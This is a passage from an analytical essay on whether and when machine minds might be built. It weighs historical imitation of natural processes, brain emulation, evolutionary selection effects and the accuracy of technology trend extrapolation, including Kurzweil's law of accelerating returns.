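In most of these cases, engineers copied the output and ignored the mechanism. Factories make ammonia with an iron catalyst at about 450°C and 200 atmospheres, while bacteria make it with an enzyme in ordinary soil. *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on the blog The Technium, makes the same point about aircraft. A propeller on a fixed wing was a way of flying unknown in biology, and the essay predicts that artificial minds will likewise think in ways that no animal does.

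The synthetic cell came closest to being a copy of a whole process. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a genome of 473 genes and put it into an existing bacterial cell, which then grew and divided. They did not know what 149 of the genes did. So people can copy something they don't understand if they copy it closely enough. But these researchers relied on a living cell for everything except the genome.

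The durations are much less reliable than they look because they depend on the chosen starting point. Flight took 104 years from Cayley's design, more than 400 from Leonardo da Vinci's drawings, and only four from the start of the Wright brothers' work. A forecaster who wants a date for machine minds would have to decide which of these starting points corresponds to the present state of AI, and the history of flight gives no basis for that choice.

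The standard for success is just as uncertain. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a target after hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light. A physicist could reasonably call this a success, but someone who wanted a power station could not, because the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

### The successes people remember

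Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn a record like this into a probability. After s successes in n attempts, the next attempt has a probability of success of (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Someone who remembers ten attempts to copy nature, nine of them successful, would give the next one a 10/12 chance of success, or about 0.83.

The rule assumes that the cases are comparable, that one began with no idea of the success rate, and that the remembered cases are a fair sample. The last assumption is doubtful here. People see aeroplanes every day, but few can name any of the inventors who failed to fly by flapping artificial wings. Suppose people remember 90% of the successes and only 15% of the failures. If they remember nine successes and one failure, there were really about ten successes and between six and seven failures. The true success rate is then 10 ÷ 16.7, or about 0.60.

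Nobody has measured how often people forget failed attempts to copy nature, so these percentages are only an illustration. The argument can keep some force even with a strong bias, since 0.60 is still better than even. What counts as a success can matter more. By Laplace's rule, the six cases in the table give 0.38 if only flight and nitrogen fixation are successes, and 0.75 if the partial successes count as well. Six hand-picked cases can't supply a real base rate, but anyone who made a longer list would also have to decide what counts as a success.

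Unfinished attempts also make it hard to test the claim that people will eventually reproduce every natural process. It would be unfair to count fusion as a permanent failure, because engineers may yet build a fusion power station. But if unfinished attempts never count as failures, hardly anything can be evidence against the claim.

It is also unclear whether minds belong in this class. Engineers could measure lift, ammonia and blood flow, and each machine had to produce only one of them, whereas a machine with human-level capability has to do many things. The Technium points out that two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a group can outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does. If the right reference class is machines that match a whole organism, it contains no clear successes.

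This comparison is probably too pessimistic, because computers are much more flexible than other machines. The same computer can play chess and translate letters, whereas a crane cannot also serve as a racing car. So the failure to build a universal physical machine is fairly weak evidence that a universal mental one cannot be built. The same difference also makes flight and ammonia production weaker evidence for machine minds, because they resemble minds no more than cranes do.

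### The existence proof

A stronger argument doesn't depend on a base rate. Minds exist, and brains are made of ordinary matter, so ordinary matter can have a mind when arranged in the right way. Even Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk that ridicules fears of an AI takeover, calls the existence of thinking minds a "proof of concept" and treats the claim that the mind arises from ordinary physics as easy for most people to accept.

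The argument is valid if "the right way" can mean an atom-by-atom copy of a brain. Anyone who rejects it has to hold that brains depend on something non-physical, or that a mind needs a particular history as well as a particular structure. It doesn't follow that a silicon chip can have a mind, because a chip is a different arrangement of different matter.

It also doesn't follow that people can build one. The Sun proves that stars are possible, but nobody has the hydrogen to make another. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that natural intelligence should give us "great confidence" that we can achieve the same "in short order", just as birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible. But every process in the table had an existence proof. Living things had been splitting water with light for billions of years before chemists tried it, and they still do it more cheaply. Existence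 proofs therefore can't explain why engineers succeeded with flight and got stuck on fusion. Nor should an existence proof raise anyone's estimate above the base rate for copying natural processes, because every process counted in that rate had one.

### The emulation argument

Chalmers tries to get from possibility to a forecast by naming a method. By emulation he means simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. His argument has three premises:

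1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.

It follows that, absent defeaters, there will be AI within centuries, which is what he means by "before long".

Chalmers supports the premise that the brain is a machine by comparing it to other organs, which all appear to be made of parts that interact according to laws. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that no computer could emulate human thought, because the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that even on this view the brain is a mechanical system, so engineers could build artificial systems that use the same quantum processes. This reply works, but if Penrose is right, decades of progress in ordinary computing may have little to do with building a mind.

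The premise that emulation would produce AI is nearly true by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour. He sets aside the objection that an emulation might lack consciousness or understanding. This makes the argument easier to defend but limits his conclusion to capability.

The remaining premise, about our future capacity, is the weakest. Chalmers says that one can simulate physical processes as closely as one likes, and that scientists keep getting better at simulating biological machines, with no apparent limit. The first claim is about what is possible with unlimited resources. The second is an extrapolation, and as with any extrapolation, we don't know how far the trend will continue or how far it needs to.

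The Technium disputes this premise. It accepts that any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation, given unlimited memory and time, but argues that real machines have neither, so only very human-like tissue will produce very human-like thought in real time. It is right that real machines have these limits, which may well rule out some emulations, but its conclusion is too strong. The same process runs at different speeds in different materials, so silicon might be too slow, fast enough, or faster than the original. Finding out would require an estimate of how much detail an emulation needs.

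In 2010 Chalmers gave human-level AI a better than even chance of arriving before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He admitted that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and that people should change their expectations because earlier predictions had failed, including many that were not obviously unreasonable.

### Evolution and luck

His other argument is that people should be able to do on purpose what evolution did without foresight. He notes that an opponent could say evolution needed enormous luck.

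Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, show how difficult it is to rule this out. They compare the hypothesis that intelligence is not hard to evolve, and appears on most planets that have life, with the hypothesis that it is so hard to evolve that only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces it. Both hypotheses predict that anyone who wonders about the question will live on a planet where intelligence evolved, because nobody exists on the other planets to wonder. This observation selection effect is an extreme form of the bias towards remembered successes, because observers always see a success on their own planet, however many other planets failed.

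Whether our existence is nevertheless evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unresolved dispute about probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms and have to work out how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

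- The Self-Sampling Assumption tells you to reason as if you were a random member of some set of observers, such as all the people God created. After heads, you were certain to be in the first ten rooms. After tails, the chance was 1 in 100. So the probability of heads is 100/101.
- The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses on which there are more observers. Before you see your room number, tails is therefore a hundred times as likely as heads. The room number cancels this out, and the probability of heads is 1/2.

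Because easy evolution would produce far more observers like us, the Self-Indication Assumption favours it so strongly that hardly any biological evidence could outweigh that support. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about the world from almost no observation of it. They add that the assumption has other odd results. For example, anyone who thinks there is any chance at all that infinitely many observers like us exist must be certain that they do.

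Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the fact that we evolved is not evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve, so one has to look at how it happened. Selection effects guarantee that each necessary step took place once among our ancestors, but not that it took place anywhere else. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use separately, as did crows and elephants. This is good evidence that the step from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal is not extremely hard. It is weaker evidence about the step to human-level intelligence, which happened only once, or about earlier steps, such as the first neurons, which all these animals inherited.

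The timing of evolution also suggests that intelligence did not require hundreds of hard steps, meaning steps that would each normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. If n such steps must happen in order, the chance of completing them all within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. Suppose the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and intelligence arrived with 1.1 billion left. Among planets where intelligence evolves in time, the share that would finish this early is 0.8ⁿ, which is about 21% for seven hard steps and about two in ten billion for a hundred.

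But the same reasoning can't show how hard each step was. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with someone who has an hour to pick five locks. If we hear only about people who succeeded, a lock that would normally take a million years will have taken them about as long as one that would normally take ten hours, because anyone who needed more than an hour is left out.

Even if intelligence evolved fairly easily, people might not be able to repeat the process. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate, in one year, all the nervous systems in a billion years of evolution. Assuming about 10²⁵ neurons were alive at any time, they put it at between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. (Their figures seem to give a lower end of about 10³⁷ for the simplest models of single neurons, or about 10³⁴ for models that treat groups of neurons as units.) The fastest supercomputer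 when they wrote ran at 10¹⁶, and they thought another century of improvement at the usual rate would not close the gap. Engineers could need far less computing power if they selected only for intelligence, but the reduction might be five orders of magnitude or twenty-five.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect does not seriously weaken the evolutionary argument, and this seems fair. But even if evolution produced intelligence without extreme luck, we can conclude that engineers will soon do the same only if we assume they are good at this kind of problem. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, the evidence for that assumption has to come from somewhere other than evolution.

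### Whether learning a mind is feasible

Some cognitive scientists claim to have proved that engineers cannot reproduce minds, at least if they rely on machine learning. The best-known version of this argument is in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues. They imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia who has perfect data on human behaviour and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They argue that her task is still intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish.

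Her data consist of pairs, each made up of a situation and what a person did in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, such that for a randomly chosen situation s

Pr[A(s) is appropriate] ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε,

where B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of those appropriate in s. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε is a margin that may be quite small. So the program needs only to beat guessing by a little. This blocks the usual reply to such results, which is that an approximate solution may be easy even when a perfect one is not.

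The proof works by reduction. It shows that a solution to this problem would also solve another that computer scientists already consider intractable. In that other problem, one is given pairs of inputs and outputs and guaranteed that either some short program predicts the outputs perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to decide which. If Dr Ingenia had a working learning method, she could apply it to these pairs and see whether it found a program that beat chance.

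Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this proof. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is another name for human-level capability.) Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour. The pairs in the other problem can come from almost any source, including a cryptographic function designed to be unpredictable. A method that learns how people behave might fail completely on those, so she could not use it to solve the other problem. For the proof to work, she would need a method that can learn every learnable pattern, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that probably none exists.

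Guerzhoy adds that if the proof were sound, replacing "human behaviour" with "labels of photographs" would prove that computers cannot learn to classify the images in ImageNet, a standard collection. Computers learned to do this in 2012. The same reasoning would even prove that they cannot learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

This objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. The proof might be repaired by showing that human behaviour contains patterns as hard to learn as a cipher, perhaps because people can carry out complicated algorithms. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that if the data included their working, the patterns might be easy to learn. A repaired proof would also have to deal with the assumptions engineers build into their systems. A report by the Dutch website Neerlandistiek (2024) describes the theorem as holding "without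 additional assumptions on the class of models", but engineers make such assumptions all the time. For example, they often design image classifiers on the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in the picture.

Guerzhoy has not shown that learning a mind is feasible, and does not claim to have. A forum post, *Computation complexity of AGI design*, suggests that designing AGI from scratch may be intractable and that evolution succeeded only because of the selection effect. These two ideas are compatible, and nobody has refuted the combination. But the argument applies only to people who have to search for a design. Someone who copies a brain already has a design, so emulation could succeed even if the forum post is right.

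### How far brain emulation has come

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Biologists published a map of their connections in 1986, and volunteers in the OpenWorm project have been working on a simulated worm since 2011. Models can now reproduce some of the worm's movements, but none reproduces everything it does. One reason is that a wiring map shows which neurons connect but not how strongly they affect each other. It also leaves out chemical signals that spread between neurons outside the mapped connections.

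Researchers have made much faster progress mapping larger brains than building working copies of them. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned an earlier version of the map into a simulation that used the same simple electrical rule for every neuron. The simulation correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming, which was impressive given how much it left out, including learning and the fly's body.

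In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. A whole mouse brain is several hundred times larger. Later that year, researchers simulated about nine million neurons of mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation ran slower than a living brain, and the researchers had to estimate much of the wiring because nobody has mapped it.

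The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, divides brain emulation into recording the activity of neurons, mapping their connections, and running models in a body. By 2025 nobody had combined all three well enough to completely emulate any animal, even the worm *C. elegans*, whose connections were mapped forty years ago. It would therefore be a mistake to predict when an emulation will arrive from how fast maps are growing.

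Neuron counts in hardware, however, have stayed well ahead of Eliasmith's exponential curve. At his rate of tenfold growth every five years, the million neurons of Stanford's Neurogrid would have grown to about a hundred million by 2025. Intel's Hala Point system, announced in 2024, supports up to 1.15 billion, and in 2025 Zhejiang University announced a machine with more than two billion. Some projects had expected billions of neurons within three or four years, and those came somewhat late.

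These figures are capacities, however. Eliasmith assumed that the simulated neurons would run in real time and interact with the real world. The neuromorphic machine at Manchester was designed for up to a billion neurons, but the realistic model of a small patch of cortex that researchers there ran on it in real time had about 77,000. Large machines are available, but scientists don't yet know what models to run on them. Eliasmith also cited the Human Brain Project's billion-euro budget as evidence, but the project ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain.

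Most of the progress in capability since he wrote has come from elsewhere. He mentioned the view that standard neural networks, trained by the usual method on a large enough scale, might be enough for complex perception, but said he was not convinced. Engineers have since built very capable systems in roughly this way, using ordinary digital chips and paying little attention to biology, much as they built aircraft without flapping wings. So his forecast of human-level capability may still come true by a route he doubted would be enough.

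### Which conclusions follow

"Machine minds will exist" can express four different claims, and the best supported is that machine minds are possible in principle. Most of that support comes from the existence proof, and someone who accepts that brains are physical hardly needs the examples of flight and ammonia.

The examples are more useful for the claim that people will eventually build machine minds. They show that engineers can often reproduce the output of a natural process without copying its mechanism or fully understanding it. This is only a modest reason to expect success, because we don't know how many failures people have forgotten or whether minds are much harder than the other cases. A forecaster could defend a starting probability of either 0.60 or 0.83, so direct evidence about AI should count for more than either figure.

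The record is almost useless for predicting dates. The three attempts in the table with an end date took between 21 and 104 years, the others are still going on, and all of these durations depend on which start date one chooses.

Past success in reproducing natural processes offers even less support for the claim that machines will be conscious. People have mostly copied the outputs of these processes, so their successes are evidence about what machines can do. A brain emulation would also copy the internal processes, which makes it a more promising candidate for consciousness on many theories, but engineers have made the least progress towards a human mind with this approach.

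## How a growth trend is extended, and how well such forecasts have done

Unlike the record of copying nature, the trend argument can give a date for machine minds (systems with human-level capability), because if a trend rises at a steady rate, we can calculate when it will reach any chosen level. Researchers have tested this kind of forecast on dozens of ordinary technologies, from transistors to beer, so we can judge the method by its results as well as its logic.

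### Fitting the line

A forecaster first chooses something to measure, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and then takes the logarithm of each year's figure. If a quantity N starts at N₀ and doubles every d years, then

log₂ N = log₂ N₀ + t/d,

so its logarithm plotted against time t is a straight line with slope 1/d. The forecaster fits a line to the data, reads the doubling time off the slope, and extends the line into the future.

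For example, transistor counts rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, which is about 25 doublings, or one every two years. If the trend continued, chips would have 32 times as many transistors after ten years and about a million times as many after forty.

The forecast depends on which years one uses. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, report that solar panels cost about $1,910 per watt in 1956, in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. The price therefore halved about every five years, and extending that trend to 2030 gives about $0.08. But since 1980 the price had fallen by only about 10% a year, or by half every seven years. Extending this slower trend gives about $0.15, nearly twice as much.

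The forecast also depends on the measure. Television sets have changed over the decades in a way that a kilowatt-hour of electricity has not. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit because it let them compare very different products, but they conceded that no single number captures how good a computer is. Choosing a measure is harder for machine minds because there is no agreed unit of mind to count.

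### Why a trend can outlast its inventions

A growth trend can be predictable even when the inventions behind it are not, just as an insurer can predict the number of car crashes in a city without knowing who will crash. Nobody in 1972 could have listed the inventions behind the next 25 doublings, but that did not make the doublings impossible to forecast. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* about solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, whose costs have fallen fairly steadily although nobody could foresee which innovations would lower them.

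One possible cause is learning from production. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage every time the total number built doubled. Economists call this Wright's law, and they use "Moore's law" for the simpler claim that a cost falls by a constant percentage every year. The two are hard to tell apart when production grows exponentially. If each doubling of total production cuts costs by 20%, and the total doubles every three years, costs fall by about 7% a year. If the doublings start to take six years, costs fall by less than 4% a year. If annual output stops growing, each doubling takes about twice as long as the one before, so costs fall more and more slowly.

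It is less clear how much of the fall in costs comes from learning. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, point out that causation can run the other way, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. They also cite findings of large improvements in technologies that firms had hardly begun to produce. But *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) cites a study of the Second World War, when governments ordered huge quantities of equipment for reasons unrelated to its price. That study indicates that extra demand does lower costs, although a plain exponential trend predicted them about as well.

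Learning from production is also a doubtful guide to machine minds, because nobody has built one yet. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that Wright studied the manufacture of fixed aeroplane designs and did not consider improvements from new designs. Chip makers can learn to make chips more cheaply by producing them, but it doesn't follow that anyone will learn to design a mind.

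Reinvested revenue is another cause. A better product sells more, and the sales pay for research on the next version. This lasts only while revenue keeps up with the cost of research. Suppose a firm spends 10% of its revenue on research, and each new generation of its product doubles the research bill but raises revenue by only 50%. After eight generations, research would consume nearly all of the revenue.

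A trend can also continue because many groups are trying different things. If ten independent lines of research each have a 20% chance of producing the next improvement this year, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. With only two lines, the chance is 36%. Having ten lines protects the trend much less if they share a weakness, such as relying on the same funder or facing the same physical limit.

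Coal power is an example of a shared limit. The cost of building coal plants fell for much of the twentieth century, but fuel now makes up about 40% of the cost of the electricity, and Farmer and Lafond found no long-term fall in the price of coal. However many inventions make the plants cheaper to build, they cannot cut the total cost by more than about 60% unless the plants also burn less coal. Typical plants already turn about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity, so even a very large improvement in efficiency could only halve the amount they burn.

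### How large an error to expect

Costs fall unevenly, so Farmer and Lafond model the logarithm of a cost as a random walk with drift, in which it changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so a bad year raises the starting point for all later years. In an ordinary fitted line, each year's deviation has no effect on the next. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts than the fitted line on average, especially over short periods.

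Let K be the typical size of a yearly shock. If a forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from the shocks that will accumulate between now and the date being forecast. The second comes from estimating the drift slightly wrong. The resulting forecast error grows in proportion to how far ahead one projects, so this term grows with the square of that distance.

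A forecast based on seven yearly changes, which require eight years of data, has a typical error of √(3 + 9/7), or about 2.1 times the yearly noise, at three years ahead. At ten years ahead, the error is √(10 + 100/7), or about 4.9 times the yearly noise. These figures assume that the forecaster knows K. A forecaster who must estimate K from the same seven changes multiplies the squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which raises the figures to about 2.5 and 6.0.

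More data reduces the typical ten-year error from 4.9 times the yearly noise to about 3.7 times, given thirty yearly changes and a known K. Even unlimited data could not reduce it below 3.2 times, because nobody can observe future shocks.

Under this formula, the expected error is especially large for long forecasts made from short records. Once τ is larger than m, most of the expected squared error comes from uncertainty about the drift. If a forecast covers twenty-five years, as in the example of Eliasmith's neuron counts, and is based on seven yearly changes, that uncertainty accounts for nearly four-fifths of the expected squared error.

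On a steep trend line, a large error in the level is only a small error in the date. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) warns that uncertainty margins "rapidly explode" under exponential growth, so that a median prediction may be of little use. On such a line, that warning applies to levels more than to dates. The table applies the ten-year figure of 4.9 to four technologies, using the rates and noise that Farmer and Lafond estimated from the full records. The error in the date is the error in the logarithm of the cost divided by that logarithm's yearly rate of decline.

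| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly noise (K) | Typical ten-year error in cost | Typical error in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | A factor of 60 | 5 years |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | A factor of 3.3 | 2.4 years |
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | A factor of 2.1 | 7 years |
| Aluminium | 2% | 0.08 | A factor of 1.5 | About 20 years |

A ten-year forecast for DNA sequencing could easily be wrong by a factor of 60 in cost but only about five years out in its date. Computing also improves quickly, so this favours the trend argument, but only if one knows how much computing power a machine mind needs. If nobody knows whether it needs a thousand or a billion times more than today's systems have, the range spans twenty doublings, or forty years at the rate of transistor counts, and a more precise trend cannot narrow it.

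### Forecasting the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means choosing a past date, making a forecast from the data available then, and comparing it with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each based on six years of data and extending up to twenty years ahead.

The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to good and bad years tending to come in runs, and they added a parameter for it to the model. They chose its value to match the errors, so the resulting match in average size is unsurprising. The test is still informative because the same value gave a good match at all twenty forecast distances, and for the spread of the errors as well as their average. Progress was slightly slower than forecast over the longest periods, although for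 forecasts of up to eleven years the difference could easily be due to chance.

Nagy and colleagues had compared formulas in an earlier test on 62 technologies, with between 10 and 39 years of data for each. Wright's law produced the best forecasts, but Moore's law did nearly as well because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. The square root of the error, measured in logarithms, grew by about 0.025 a year.

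Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Beer, for example, was among the easiest technologies to forecast. A forecaster therefore gains little by arguing for Wright's formula over Moore's, and has more reason to worry about whether the technology is predictable.

More complicated formulas did not help. Nagy and colleagues dropped one that combined the two laws because it fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors in its forecasts. This problem, called overfitting, occurs when a formula is so flexible that it fits the noise in the data. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar result from tests of yearly predictions, from 2005 to 2023, of whether the frontier of a technological capability would advance. Adding twenty indicators about the products on the market made the predictions worse in most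 years and made the more confident ones overconfident.

Way and colleagues used Wright's law to forecast the cost of energy. Earlier tests of their method, on 50 technologies and about 6,000 forecasts, had found errors close to the expected size. When they applied it to past data on solar power, wind and batteries, most actual costs fell inside the 95% range. The forecasts for electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen, were less accurate because the record was short and erratic. Way and colleagues concluded that a rapid switch to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars and had about an 80% chance of costing less than keeping the present system.

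These tests make the method look more accurate than it would be in practice, because both Way and colleagues and Lafond and colleagues gave the formula the actual figures for later production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. Even with a fixed scenario for production, Way and colleagues' 95% range for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour.

Expert opinion, the usual alternative to extending a trend, has often done worse. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, while official forecasts underestimated progress in solar power. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that *MIT Technology Review* had a poor record of picking breakthrough technologies. The paper suggests that watching for components that are already improving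 quickly, such as chips and lasers, might work better. This is a good reason to take trends seriously, but extending them may still be too inaccurate to date an event fifty years away, even where it beats expert opinion.

### The technologies that did not improve

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, corn, sugar and nuclear power. This was reasonable because they wanted to study technologies that improve. But they chose the technologies using the whole record, and a forecaster in the past would have had only the early part. A technology that got cheaper for ten years and then more expensive for ten might have looked promising at the halfway point but been left out of the test.

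The original collection was not a random sample either, because the researchers used whatever data they could find. Way and colleagues say that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after adjusting for inflation. In mining, a typical case, companies have become much better at finding and extracting minerals but have also used up the deposits that were easiest to reach.

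So the tests support the claim that if a technology has been improving exponentially for years, it will probably keep improving at a similar rate for another decade or so. Computing clearly has such a record, as do several measures of AI. Machine minds don't, because there is no series of slightly worse machine minds whose costs anyone could plot. The forecaster has to plot something else, such as chips or test scores, and then rely on a bridge premise to connect that trend to machine minds.

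### When trends break upwards

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the main limitation of extrapolation is that it assumes continuity, so it cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. Critics of the trend argument usually have plateaus in mind, but extrapolation can also underestimate progress.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in 38 historical trends for its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Twelve of the trends (32%) had at least one jump of more than a century that was clearly out of line with the past. The first nuclear weapons brought a jump of about seven thousand years in the energy released per kilogram of explosive.

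These jumps are less common than the 32% figure suggests. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat their results as a rough upper bound. On average, they found 0.001 large and clear jumps per trend per year, which would give a trend about a 5% chance of such a jump in fifty years. They found no jump equal to even ten years of progress in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition.

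Whether there is a jump also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were a huge leap in energy per kilogram, but it is unclear whether they improved energy per dollar at all. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that gradual progress can produce a jump when a technology must pass a threshold before it can compete. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour in 1903. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aeroplanes did not have the range until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the fastest liners. Sixteen years of gradual improvement therefore appeared in the Atlantic speed record all at once.

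Grace adds that people could have predicted some of these jumps by watching the right trend. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds, and a ballistic missile has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean. Anyone who followed rocket speeds could have predicted that the speed record for delivering a weapon across the Atlantic would leap as soon as rockets had the range. A similar threshold could matter for AI, since a machine may be of little use until it is reliable enough to work alone, and may then replace a whole team.

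Some jumps begin a faster trend. The highest temperature at which any known material conducted electricity without resistance rose by about 0.4 degrees a year until researchers discovered a new family of ceramic superconductors in the 1980s. Afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. A forecaster who saw the jump but kept the old rate would have been wrong again within a year or two.

Some evidence suggests a milder speed-up in AI progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts AI models on a common scale of capability and extends the trend to October 2028. It reports that the same method, applied in September 2024, would have slightly underestimated later progress. That error would have made a predicted date too late, whereas critics of the trend argument usually warn that such dates are too early.

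### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil makes the boldest use of trends. According to his law of accelerating returns, evolution and technology speed up because each stage provides better tools for creating the next, so the doubling time itself gets shorter. In a 2001 essay, he calculated that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. He expects human-level AI by 2029.

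His best evidence is the price of computing. He plotted calculations per second per thousand dollars over the twentieth century, across electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and chips. He argues that each technology follows an S-curve and eventually reaches its limits, but that another replaces it in time to continue the trend. Other researchers have also found that computing improved faster than exponentially over long periods. Nagy and colleagues cite this finding, but conclude from it only that Moore's law may be a poor approximation over long spans. The five technologies also give only four transitions, which is little evidence that a replacement will always arrive in time.

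His evidence for a general law is much weaker. He plotted major events in the history of life and technology, from the first cells to the personal computer, and showed that the gaps between them shrink steadily toward the present. The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had chosen events to fit the line, and that recent events seem more important to us because they are familiar. Kurzweil had tried to answer this objection in advance in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by plotting fifteen lists of events from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. All fifteen showed roughly the same pattern.

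This reply shows that Kurzweil did not rig the list, but it doesn't remove the bias towards recent events, which the other authors probably shared. Suppose a historian picks one important event from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million, and so on down to ten years ago. The gap after each event is nine-tenths of its age, so the gaps shrink tenfold each time and form a straight line on Kurzweil's type of graph. A historian in the year 1500 could have drawn the same line leading up to 1500. The pattern may therefore reflect how people remember history rather than how it happened.

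Accelerating trends have also failed before. AI Impacts found that the size of British warships had followed a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. In 1858 the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. A curve that heads for infinity must eventually stop fitting, and the earlier data may contain no sign that it will.

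In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 specific predictions he had made in the 1990s for the year 2009, and judged 86% correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, later asked volunteers to rate a similar set, and they judged only a little over 40% true or weakly true. When he repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, the volunteers rated more than half plainly false.

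This is still a respectable record for such detailed predictions ten years ahead, and it would be unfair to expect a perfect score. But it shows how easily a forecaster can be right about a trend and wrong about its consequences. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to computers. Computers became much faster, as he expected, but most people kept typing. His forecast for 2029 also infers what machines will be able to do from growth in computing power, and its outcome is not yet known.

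### Why people underestimate exponential growth

Supporters of the trend argument sometimes reply to sceptics that people find exponential growth hard to grasp. Experiments support this. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an imaginary pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to predict its value five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index would reach about 22,000. About two-thirds of the participants gave an answer less than a tenth of that.

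People make the same error outside the laboratory. In March 2020 Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans thought the coronavirus was spreading roughly linearly. Warning people about the error improved their estimates and increased their support for social distancing.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another case of people failing to understand the exponential function. That may be true, but Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiments cannot establish it. The researchers knew the right answer because they had chosen the rule that generated the numbers. No such rule is known for AI, and the two sides disagree about whether its growth will stay exponential.

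Suppose a quantity has been doubling every two years, a trend that gives 32-fold growth in ten years, and someone predicts only fivefold growth over the next ten. This person may have misjudged the curve, or may understand it perfectly and expect the doublings to stop after about four and a half years. The prediction is the same either way, so one has to ask for the reasons behind it. The experiments explain why someone might get the arithmetic wrong, but they don't refute an argument that money or electricity will run short.

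People who know about the bias can also overcorrect. If they have learned to distrust the feeling that a projection is absurd, they may stop noticing when one really is, as with the projection of infinitely large ships in the 1860s.

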